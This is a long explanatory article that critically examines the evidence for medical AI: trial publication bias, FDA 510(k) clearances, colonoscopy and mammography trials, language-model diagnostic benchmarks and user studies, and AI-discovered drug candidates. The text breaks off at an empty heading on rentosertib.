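The figure could have innocent explanations. Teams may run trials only on their most promising tools, or the tools may have larger effects than the teams planned for, which makes success more likely. But the figure would also be high if some failed trials were never published. Nearly two in three registered randomised trials of medical AI had disclosed no results within three years of finishing, and Han and colleagues warn that publication bias is likely.

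Doctors' expectations could also raise the success rate. A doctor usually knows whether the software is on, and one who hopes it will work may search more carefully when it is. Plana and colleagues reviewed 41 trials and had at least some concern about how researchers measured the outcome in 19 of them, but they judged only seven of the 41 to be at high risk of bias overall. In trials of other medical treatments, typically about half are at high risk, so AI trials are not unusually bad by this measure.

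Han's 81% describes published trials, and most products on the market have never had one, so a hospital can't use that figure to estimate how likely the next product is to work.

### How devices reach the American market

Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the *predicate*. The predicate may have entered the market the same way. Device C can therefore get clearance because it resembles device B, which got clearance because it resembled device A, without anyone having shown that any of them helps patients.

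New drugs and the highest-risk devices, by contrast, need clinical trials before approval. A device without a predicate can take the De Novo route, in which the manufacturer has to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

The 510(k) route makes sense for many products. If a program measures the size of a heart chamber as well as an existing program does, few people would want to wait for a trial to test whether it extends lives. The route is harder to defend when a manufacturer uses the clearance as evidence that its program will improve care.

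*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports how few trials turn up for the devices on the American market:

| AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All devices | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Linked to results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | 12 | 0.9% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
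| Linked to a trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes here include survival, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. For 28 of the 34 devices, the trial's main outcome was accuracy or another surrogate. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the authorised devices but only three of the 34 with a trial.

The real number of trials is certainly higher than 34. The researchers took trial registration numbers from the FDA's public device summaries, which date from a device's clearance and so can't list trials that began afterwards. They also searched by device name for published studies of patient outcomes, but that would miss trials that measured something else.

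MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, can be used to check this count. It tested Transpara, a commercial program that the FDA has cleared, and it was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. But none of the 34 trials is listed as taking place in a single country outside the United States, so MASAI could be included only as the one trial whose location the researchers couldn't determine. In Han's review, 52 of the 86 trials took place in a single country outside the United States, so the method has probably missed many others.

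The omissions don't change the overall picture much. Even with two missed trials for every one counted, about 7.5% of the devices would have a trial. Omissions matter more for the figure of three, since three more trials would double it. That figure also includes any trial that measured patient outcomes, whether or not patients did better.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) stresses that the other devices are not necessarily unsafe or ineffective. The count also has no comparison group of ordinary medical devices, many of which reach the market by the same route, so it can't show that AI is worse. Software also poses its own obstacle to testing, because a manufacturer may update a program several times during a trial, and hospitals may be using a different version by the time the results appear.

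### Colonoscopy: more polyps, but fewer cancers?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video as the doctor works and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

No other use of medical AI has had as many randomised trials. Gastroenterology accounts for 37 of the 86 trials in Han's review, and 29 of the 37 had a favourable main result. Early trials reported large gains in the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. These are three of the trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues describe:

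| Trial | Patients | Detection rate without AI | Detection rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2020 | 685 | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| China, 2020 (Gong) | 704 | 8% | 16% |
| China, 2020 (Su) | 623 | 16.5% | 28.9% |

Detection rates without AI differed greatly between trials. Doctors in the first Chinese trial found adenomas in fewer of their patients with AI than the Italian doctors did without it. The patients probably had different risks of bowel cancer, but even so, if AI doubles detection in one clinic, it would be a mistake to expect the same in a clinic that already detects five times as many adenomas. A British trial with 614 patients found no statistically significant increase in adenoma detection, its main outcome, although AI increased the detection of polyps from 71.6% to 79.2%.

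In some trials, each patient has two colonoscopies in a row, one with AI and one without, in random order. Anything found only in the second examination counts as missed in the first. In a trial with 230 patients in Italy, Britain and the United States, doctors missed 15.5% of adenomas when they used AI first and 32.4% when they started without it. It seems clear that the software helps doctors see adenomas they would otherwise miss.

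It's much less clear that finding more polyps prevents cancer. Most small polyps never become dangerous. The ones that matter most are *advanced adenomas*, which are larger or look more abnormal under a microscope. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase the detection of advanced adenomas. If the extra polyps are mostly small and harmless, patients have more tissue removed and more follow-up examinations for little benefit. However, advanced adenomas are rarer, so trials are less likely to detect a real increase in the number found.

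Wuhan University and the companies Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm ran 24 of the 37 trials, so the trials were also less independent than 37 separate studies would be. A doctor who volunteers for a company's trial may pay more attention to the software than one who finds it already installed. Studies of routine practice have found smaller gains, or none. Two of the randomised trials, one in community practice and one on detecting advanced growths, also missed their main outcome, though each reported an improvement in a secondary one.

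Guideline panels have split over whether to recommend the software. Panels that accept adenoma detection as a good substitute for cancer prevention can cite dozens of successful trials, but those that want to see fewer cancers or deaths have almost no evidence to use, because all but one of the gastroenterology trials in Han's review had a main outcome related to detection or accuracy. Procedure time also matters. Of the 32 gastroenterology trials that measured it, 12 found that AI made the procedure longer and only two found that it made it shorter.

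Doctors who get used to the software may also become worse at finding polyps without it. In an ordinary trial, this loss of skill could look like a benefit of the software. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients before they start using AI, and the software doesn't help them at all. If they come to rely on it and their unaided rate falls to 25%, AI will appear to raise detection from 25% to 30% in a trial. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the same doctors' unaided results before and after they start using AI, and check that the patients in the two periods are similar.

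### Breast screening in Sweden: a claim that held up

The makers of older mammogram software promised that it would help radiologists catch more cancers. The MASAI trial also tested whether AI could safely replace much of the radiologists' reading.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. The program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

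Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. If most mammograms had one reader and the rest had two, this implies that about one in eight had a second reader. Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers without increasing false alarms.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

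The trial aimed to show that AI was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly succeeded because 18% is below the 20% margin.

Many announcements went further. Lund University reported 12% fewer interval cancers without mentioning the uncertainty, and AusDoc's headline credited AI with cutting them by 12%. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12% reduction in breast cancer diagnoses in the following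 years, which would be a different and much larger achievement. AuntMinnie's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reversed the result, although the article correctly describes the numbers as comparable.

Lund University and several news reports also highlighted a 27% reduction in aggressive types of interval cancer, from 59 cases to 43. This is more suggestive, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, and the trial's paper reports the comparison only descriptively.

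The 29% increase in cancers found at screening is more solid, but its value to patients depends on how the extra cancers would have progressed if screening had missed them. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all of these extra cancers would soon have caused symptoms, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were 11 fewer. Most of the other 65 or so could be slow-growing cancers that the next round of screening would have found anyway, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some could be overdiagnosed.

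For the same reason, the improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is weaker evidence than it looks. Finding more harmless cancers raises the share of known cancers that screening catches, even if it misses as many dangerous ones as before. Overdiagnosis probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive kind, which is more likely to be harmless. A second round of screening would help settle the question, since it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI had mostly found them early. But the trial covered only one round, according to AJMC.

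MASAI showed that radiologists could do 44% less reading without a large increase in the cancers they miss. It did not show that AI saves lives, and wasn't designed to. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so the reduced workload benefits a screening service even if no woman lives longer because of it. Many Swedish regions have started to use the method.

### How often has anyone tested a gain twice?

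Nobody seems to have counted how often the promised benefits of medical AI have been tested in a second randomised trial, or what share of them were confirmed. Ceccarelli and colleagues found no two trials of the same system in the same clinical setting among the 54 they reviewed. That can't be true of the whole field, since Medtronic and Wision AI each ran six of the gastroenterology trials in Han's review. But colonoscopy is unusual, and most other tools with a successful trial have been tested in only one.

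In their review of heart trials, Ong and colleagues combined the results of trials that tested similar tools. Three trials had found that programs analysing the heart's electrical signals or sounds helped doctors to detect heart failure or a weakly pumping heart. TRICORDER was the fourth and by far the largest. With all four combined, detection was 1.22 times as high with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 2.14, so the average effect could be a fall in detection or a large rise.

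The four trials tested different things, which may explain why their results differed. In one of the successful trials, with 22,641 American patients, the program increased new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. It analysed electrocardiograms that doctors had already ordered and put its result in the patient's record, whereas the British doctors had to remember to pick up a new stethoscope.

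Repeated testing can also support a claim that one trial left uncertain. In a 2020 trial, an app that coached people with high blood pressure lowered it by only 2 points more than the comparison, and chance could have explained the difference. When Ong and colleagues combined three trials of such apps, the average reduction was about 3 points and statistically significant, although they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Three trials of programs that analyse scans together found about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and other major events, but the result lost statistical significance when any one trial was left out.

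When MASAI's final results appeared in early 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported any. Its 44% reduction in reading workload comes from one program in one country, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same method would have no second reading to remove.

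## Large language models: from examination scores to real patients

The programs in most of those trials do one job, such as marking polyps or scoring mammograms. A *large language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, is trained on vast amounts of text and will answer almost any medical question. That range makes it harder to test, because a trial of one use, such as helping doctors diagnose pneumonia, can leave hundreds of others untested.

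Researchers have mostly tested large language models without data from real patients. Chen and colleagues reviewed 4,609 studies, of which 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style questions. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were randomised trials. Language models helped with the review, so some studies may be misclassified. But even if the review missed as many trials as it found, fewer than one study in a hundred would be a randomised trial.

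The models did better than humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. The other two-thirds may include ties, so humans didn't necessarily win most of the comparisons. The results depended heavily on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had.

### Passing examinations

Language models made headlines in 2022 and 2023 for passing medical licensing examinations. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports that models now get near-perfect scores, but argues that such tests don't reflect how complex and varied clinical practice is.

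Passing a medical exam is stronger evidence of clinical ability for a doctor than for a language model. A young doctor who passes has also spent years with patients, so her score comes with other skills, such as noticing that someone is too embarrassed to mention a symptom. A language model can get the same score without having those skills.

Exam questions also leave out much of a doctor's work. Somebody has already talked to the patient, picked out the details that matter and made sure that one of the listed answers is right. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argue that such questions can overstate a model's competence and hide faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering too many tests.

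Another problem is that a model's training data may include public exam questions and their answers. Outsiders can rarely check for this form of data leakage.

Benchmarks can still influence which products hospitals choose. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study that compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on several medical benchmarks. But doctors may use the specialised tools mainly to find guidelines and check their sources, and a test of that task could produce a different result.

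### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a system called the AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The developers of INTERNIST-1 had used the journal's cases long before.

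The test behind the claim was a real improvement on exam questions. Nori and colleagues turned 304 cases into interactive puzzles. The player, a doctor or a program, starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. One language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test the published case doesn't mention, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and the system adds up what the tests would have cost.

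MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper options, and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the panel, focused on an antibiotic as the possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

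The comparison group was 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. Half had at least 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, and Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, chatbots or any other outside source. The doctors got 20% right on average, and the best got 41%.

The ban was reasonable because the doctors could have found the published cases online, but it also took away help that doctors normally have. A family doctor with a baffling patient can look up the symptoms, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The "four times" figure in the announcement comes from comparing the system with generalists who could do none of these things, on cases that editors had chosen for being difficult and instructive.

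The system attempted all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only 56. This difference didn't favour the system, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 were too recent to have been in the models' training data, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the result.

A more serious limit is that every patient in the test had something worth diagnosing. A program that always suspects a rare disease can do well on such cases, and the results don't show how often it would alarm a healthy person. Most people who see a doctor about tiredness don't have a disease unusual enough to be published in a journal. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this limit and write that their results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of the system. The announcement's figures were accurate, but its title claimed far more than they supported.

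Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. Without the panel, o3 got 78.6% of the cases right. The standard panel raised this to 81.9%, a gain too small to be statistically significant, though it cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. The 85.5% figure came from running several panels and combining their answers.

### The doctors get their books back

In October 2026 *Science* published newer results for MAI-DxO from an improved test, which let some doctors consult reference materials and included 325 records of patients admitted from an emergency department. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), give the figures.

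| Cases | Comparison group | Doctors' accuracy | MAI-DxO's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 | Generalists without outside sources | 20% | Up to 85.5% |
| Journal cases, 2026 | Generalists without reference materials | 22% | 83% |
| Journal cases, 2026 | Generalists with reference materials | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency department records, 2026 | Generalists | 47% | 80% |

Doctors who could look things up scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who couldn't. The panel made a smaller difference to OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 78.9% alone and 83.2% with the panel. Some doctors may have found the published case while searching, in which case 36% overstates their ability.

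The system's lead was smaller on the emergency records, at 33.5 percentage points instead of 47. These patients had more common illnesses, but all were ill enough to need admission. It is unclear whether the lead would shrink further among people with ordinary coughs and headaches.

The system compares better with doctors when cost is considered as well as accuracy. The doctors with reference materials ordered tests with an estimated average cost of $4,725 per case, compared with $5,430 for the standard system. But a version with a budget got 80.9% of cases right, more than twice those doctors' rate, at an estimated $2,241 per case, less than half their average.

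Different comparison groups can produce very different headlines. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, says at the top that MAI-DxO is up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors. That figure comes from a comparison with doctors who had no reference materials. The ratio was 2.3 against doctors who had them, and 1.7 on the emergency records.

According to a Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and none of the comparison groups included specialists, who usually handle such cases. Whether their absence matters depends on the care a patient would otherwise get. A generalist with reference materials is the right comparison for a village with one family doctor and an internet connection, and there the result is impressive.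 But patients in a city with a teaching hospital would otherwise see a team of specialists, and the study doesn't show how the system compares with one.

Microsoft's announcement was titled *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and the company's AI chief called the result an important step towards that goal. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft hopes that future systems will surpass the best clinical teams. The forecast has no date, and the study provides little support for it because no clinical teams took part.

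### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) had tested a different model in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026. The model, OpenAI's o1, works through a problem in steps before it answers. On 143 of the journal's cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 52% of the time, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Both figures are fair, but a doctor given the list still has to choose from it.

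The researchers also used records from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They graded the model's diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

This is stronger evidence than a high score on journal cases, because the patients were not selected for having puzzling illnesses and the records contained whatever busy staff had written down. The 12-point lead is also much smaller than the one in Microsoft's test, and probably closer to what an ordinary hospital could expect.

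The headline *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), from Michigan Public, is still easy to misread. The patients were real, but other doctors had already treated them, so the model's answers couldn't affect anyone's care. A model that reads a patient's record also depends on the nurse or doctor who examined the patient and wrote the record. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Narang describes the lead over physicians as being on "some common clinical reasoning tasks".

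In October 2026 the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI outperforms doctors, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports their complaint that calling AI smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise. Even if it does, that isn't evidence about who diagnoses better, and physicians have a stake in the answer. A much stronger objection is that the studies left out specialists and living patients.

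### When a person has to use the answer

A patient or doctor has to describe the problem to the model, read its reply and decide what to do. Much can go wrong in these steps, even if the model would answer a written case correctly.

A randomised study led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford tested this with members of the public, who used language models to make decisions about realistic medical scenarios. Rudzicz (2026), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, gives the main results:

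| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

The drop in the first row is very large. People may leave out an important symptom because they don't know it matters. They may also see the right condition in the model's list of suggestions but choose a different one. Neither problem arises when a researcher pastes the whole scenario into the model.

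The second row shows that even on their own, the models chose the right level of care (such as staying at home or going to an emergency department) little more than half the time. People using them did worse, but only by about 12 percentage points.

Doctors should be better than patients at describing a case to a language model, but they can still ignore a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Exam scores don't measure how clinicians and a model work together, so two studies tested this. A team led by Ethan Goh tested physicians with GPT-4 in 2024, and Penda Health tried out a language model with clinicians in its Kenyan clinics.

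Studies of other diagnostic software show that doctors can benefit from a program without getting the most out of it. Rudzicz describes an image-reading program for macular degeneration that made 23 of 24 clinicians more accurate. A combined measure of their accuracy rose from about 38 to 46 out of 100. But clinicians with the program didn't always do better than the program alone, so some of them must have overruled it when it was right. In a trial described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), certified diagnostic software didn't make doctors' diagnoses more accurate, but it saved them time, which might still be useful to a hospital short of doctors.

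Saving time is also the main promise of AI note-taking, in which a program listens to a consultation and drafts the record. This is a modest claim, which holds if doctors spend 16 minutes less a day on paperwork and the notes are as accurate as before, even if no patient gets healthier. Randomised trials can test it well because researchers can measure the time saved within weeks, but they also need to check the notes for invented or missing findings, since a doctor who has to correct every draft may save no time.

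By March 2026, more than 100,000 clinicians were using Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which drafts notes and letters, according to 凤凰网. Doctors notice whether a tool saves them work, so wide use is somewhat better evidence here than it was for mammography software. But hospitals often choose the software, and doctors can misjudge their own time, so the trials are still worth running.

### Stress tests

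A *stress test* changes a question in a way that shouldn't confuse a competent doctor, or removes something the answer depends on. If a model still picks the right answer after the X-ray is removed, it may have guessed from the wording or recognised the question, a shortcut like identifying a hospital from a metal marker.

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published one such study, *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. One of the researchers, the cardiologist Eric Topol, said the models were "not ready" and listed faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and invented information (Topol (2026)). *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), apparently an earlier version, came from Microsoft Research, part of the company that built MAI-DxO. It tested six leading models on six widely used medical benchmarks and found that their performance was fragile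 despite high scores, and that the benchmarks measured quite different things, although people treat them as interchangeable.

One objection is that these models were already old when the study appeared. Topol names GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nori and colleagues had used Claude 4 in 2025, the study that TechTarget describes used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Microsoft's October paper included GPT-5.5. A June 2026 statement that AI models "are" not ready therefore rested partly on models that their developers had already replaced more than once.

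This weakens the conclusion about current models much more than the finding about benchmarks. If a model can score well on a set of questions without using the images, a high score on those questions is weak evidence of ability for any model, including next year's. *The Illusion of Readiness* also reported that newer models could be at least as fragile as older ones despite scoring higher. The trend could have reversed since then, but showing that would require rerunning the test.

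Some stress tests are less informative than their headline numbers make them appear. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared seven models. On ordinary questions about which problem was most urgent, five got 39 out of 40 right, and a small model with 8 billion parameters was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5. When the researchers added distracting information, the models' scores on a special index ranged from 0.64 to 4.98, a 7.8-fold difference.

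A score of 39 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%, so 40 easy questions could hardly have distinguished a good model from a very good one. The index behind the 7.8-fold difference combines how much relevant information a model found with how much irrelevant material it included and how concise it was. A model can therefore lose points by being long-winded, so the difference doesn't mean that the worst model made 7.8 times as many dangerous mistakes.

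A test of a product already in public use gave a more worrying result. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, producing 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The emergencies it misjudged included diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

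The 960 responses are weaker evidence than 960 separate cases would be, because they come from 60 cases, only some of which were emergencies. The exact rate might be quite different with other cases. The researchers also wrote clear descriptions, and a real patient with ketoacidosis may be too confused to write one.

### Do published studies understate current models?

The dispute over this evidence is partly a misunderstanding, because the two sides often make compatible claims. Critics point out that a benchmark measures how well a model answers when given a well-described case, so a high score doesn't establish that patients benefit.

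Few researchers on either side would deny this. Nori and colleagues call for tests in everyday practice. In the NEJM AI interview *Beyond the Hype*, Xiao Liu, a clinician at both the University of Birmingham and Microsoft AI, discusses how to evaluate these systems. The interview's introduction says the promise of medical AI is better care and "not simply better performance", and warns against letting familiar methods get in the way of learning something new in medicine.

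Defenders of these models reply to critics that the models improve faster than researchers can run and publish trials, so a published trial has usually tested a weaker model than those now available. They conclude that published studies must understate what current systems can do for patients.

The first part of this reply is mostly right. On Microsoft's test, GPT-4o got 49.3% of cases right and the later o3 got 78.6%. Publication can also be slow. Nori and colleagues cited a 2024 version of the Brodeur study, which didn't appear in *Science* until April 2026. The review by Chen and colleagues only covers work up to September 2025.

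Progress has been slower on some measures, though, and a newer model doesn't guarantee a much better score. GPT-5 on its own scored 78.9% on the journal cases in the 2026 paper, almost the same as o3 a year earlier. The test may have changed between the two versions, and some of the cases that models still miss may be close to impossible.

The reply's conclusion holds only where the model's ability limited the result. Bean's study allows a rough check. Suppose people using a chatbot keep achieving the same fraction of the model's success rate when it works alone. For identifying conditions, that fraction is at most 34.5 ÷ 94.9, or about 36%, so a perfect model would raise people's success from about 34% to 36%, too small a gain to matter much. For choosing the level of care, the fraction is at most 44.2 ÷ 56.3, or about 79%, so a perfect model could raise their success from 44% to 79%.

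The calculation is crude, since some people would have chosen correctly without any help, but it shows that within one study, better models could greatly change one result and barely change another. ChatGPT Health missed emergencies even though the cases were clearly described, so a better model could fix much of that problem, and may already have done so.

Whether a doctor accepts good advice depends much more on the doctor and the working routine than on the model. A more accurate model might earn more trust over time, but the alerts in earlier trials failed partly because doctors disregarded them, and doctors can disregard accurate alerts just as easily.

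A better chatbot might also correct some of the mistakes people make in using it. If someone with a headache didn't mention a stiff neck, for example, it might ask about one. If it did, the 36% in the calculation would rise. Microsoft's test rewards this sort of questioning, which older exam-style tests didn't measure. But the "patient" in it is a language model that answers in clinical language from a complete file, while real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes lie about how much they drink.

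The objection that a study used outdated models is a good reason to doubt a finding that a model lacks some ability, but a poor reason to assume a benefit that nobody has measured. If a hospital can't rely on a disappointing trial because the model has since changed, it can't simply assume that a successful trial's results apply to the new model either, although success with an older model is usually encouraging.

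Critics sometimes overlook that waiting to adopt AI can also harm patients. Rudzicz points out that exaggerated fear of AI can deprive people of useful tools, such as eye screening where there are no specialists. Someone who can't reach a doctor may be better off with a chatbot that makes mistakes than with no help. But this too depends on how people use it, since bad advice that keeps a patient with ketoacidosis at home could be worse than no advice.

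By late 2026, researchers had begun to test newer systems with patients. In October, Beth Israel Deaconess published a feasibility study of Google's AMIE, a system that takes a patient's history by text. According to 凤凰网, 98 patients chatted with it at home before an appointment while a doctor supervised each conversation live, and the doctor they were about to see could read the transcript or a summary.

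A study of this size can show that patients will use the system and that clinics can fit it into their work, but it can't rule out rare dangers. If AMIE made a serious mistake in 1% of conversations, there would still be a 37% chance that none of the 98 conversations contained one.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital, where emergency patients will interact with it directly. Researchers will compare its assessment of how urgently each patient needs care with a doctor's independent assessment. This will show whether the system stays accurate when patients are frightened, in pain or vague about their symptoms. Finding out whether patients do better because of it would require the hospital to let its assessments change who gets seen first.

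## AI-discovered drugs: announcements against trial results

Companies also use AI to look for new drugs. Unlike most AI devices, a new drug can't go on sale without clinical trials, so a company that announces one must eventually show results in patients.

### What "AI-discovered" can mean

The term has no official definition, and software can help with several quite different jobs:

- *choosing the target*, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug should act on;
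- *designing the drug* that acts on it;
- *repurposing*, which means finding a new use for an existing drug or compound;
- *choosing the patients*, or the disease, in which to test it.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at AI programmes at small drug companies. Most programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for an already known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful used it for both.

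Calling a drug "AI-discovered" affects who gets credit for it. Suppose biologists spend twenty years showing that a certain protein drives a disease. A company's software then suggests 500 molecules that might block the protein, chemists make and test the best 50, and one becomes a drug. The company can call the drug AI-discovered, but the biologists might reasonably feel they made the discovery. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, says that every AI-assisted drug it lists also needed extensive chemistry and laboratory testing to reach trials.

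Phase I trials test a drug's safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and Phase II trials test whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase III trials compare the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Regulators then decide whether to approve it.

### Early announcements and what followed

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had entered Phase I trials. They said the early research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. The BBC reported it as a world first for machine learning in medicine. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes the announcement and notes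 that work on the drug stopped two years later.

DSP-1181 had a favourable safety record. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* argues that companies often drop drugs because of competition or business strategy rather than a fault in the molecule. That's true, but a drug can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the software that designed it, which companies rarely mention when they announce a success.

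Exscientia's next candidates did no better. In October 2023 it stopped a trial of EXS21546, a cancer drug, because it doubted it could find a dose that was both effective and safe enough. Two years later Bristol Myers Squibb dropped EXS4318, another Exscientia drug, while cutting costs, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the drug worked.

BenevolentAI tested BEN-2293, a skin treatment for eczema, on 91 adults for 28 days. The treatment was safe, but in April 2023 the company reported that the trial had missed its goals for both itch and inflammation. The company then cut 180 jobs.

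REC-994 shows how an early result can mislead even when a company does a proper trial. The drug was for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. Recursion, an American company, used its software to pick out the molecule, then randomly assigned 62 patients to a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. After a year, brain lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on the placebo.

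With about 20 patients in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. Lesion size was only one of many measures, and Medthority lists six others that showed no difference between the drug and the placebo. New bleeds occurred at about the same rate in every group, and the low dose did no better than the placebo on lesions. Headlines about the trial ranged from RTTNews' *Recursion Presents Promising Phase 2 Data for REC-994 in CCM* to Fierce Biotech's *Recursion's phase 2 brain disease trial yields scant evidence of efficacy*.

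Recursion then kept the trial going and moved patients from the placebo to the high dose. These patients should have started to improve if the drug worked, but they didn't, and the patients who had been taking the high dose all along didn't keep their apparent gains. In the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion's REC-994* (2025), the company says the results were similar to what it would expect without treatment. Recursion deserves some credit for running the extension and disclosing the results.

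A patient group has since taken over the drug and hopes to find out who responded to it, according to the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *REC-994 Assets Transferred*. This will be difficult with only 62 people, because some will have improved by chance, and anyone who looks for a trait they share will probably find one.

None of these failures shows that AI is bad at finding drugs. Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026) write in *AI in Drug Discovery* that about 90% of drugs that enter trials never get approved, so we'd expect a short list of failures from any method.

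### Rentosertib

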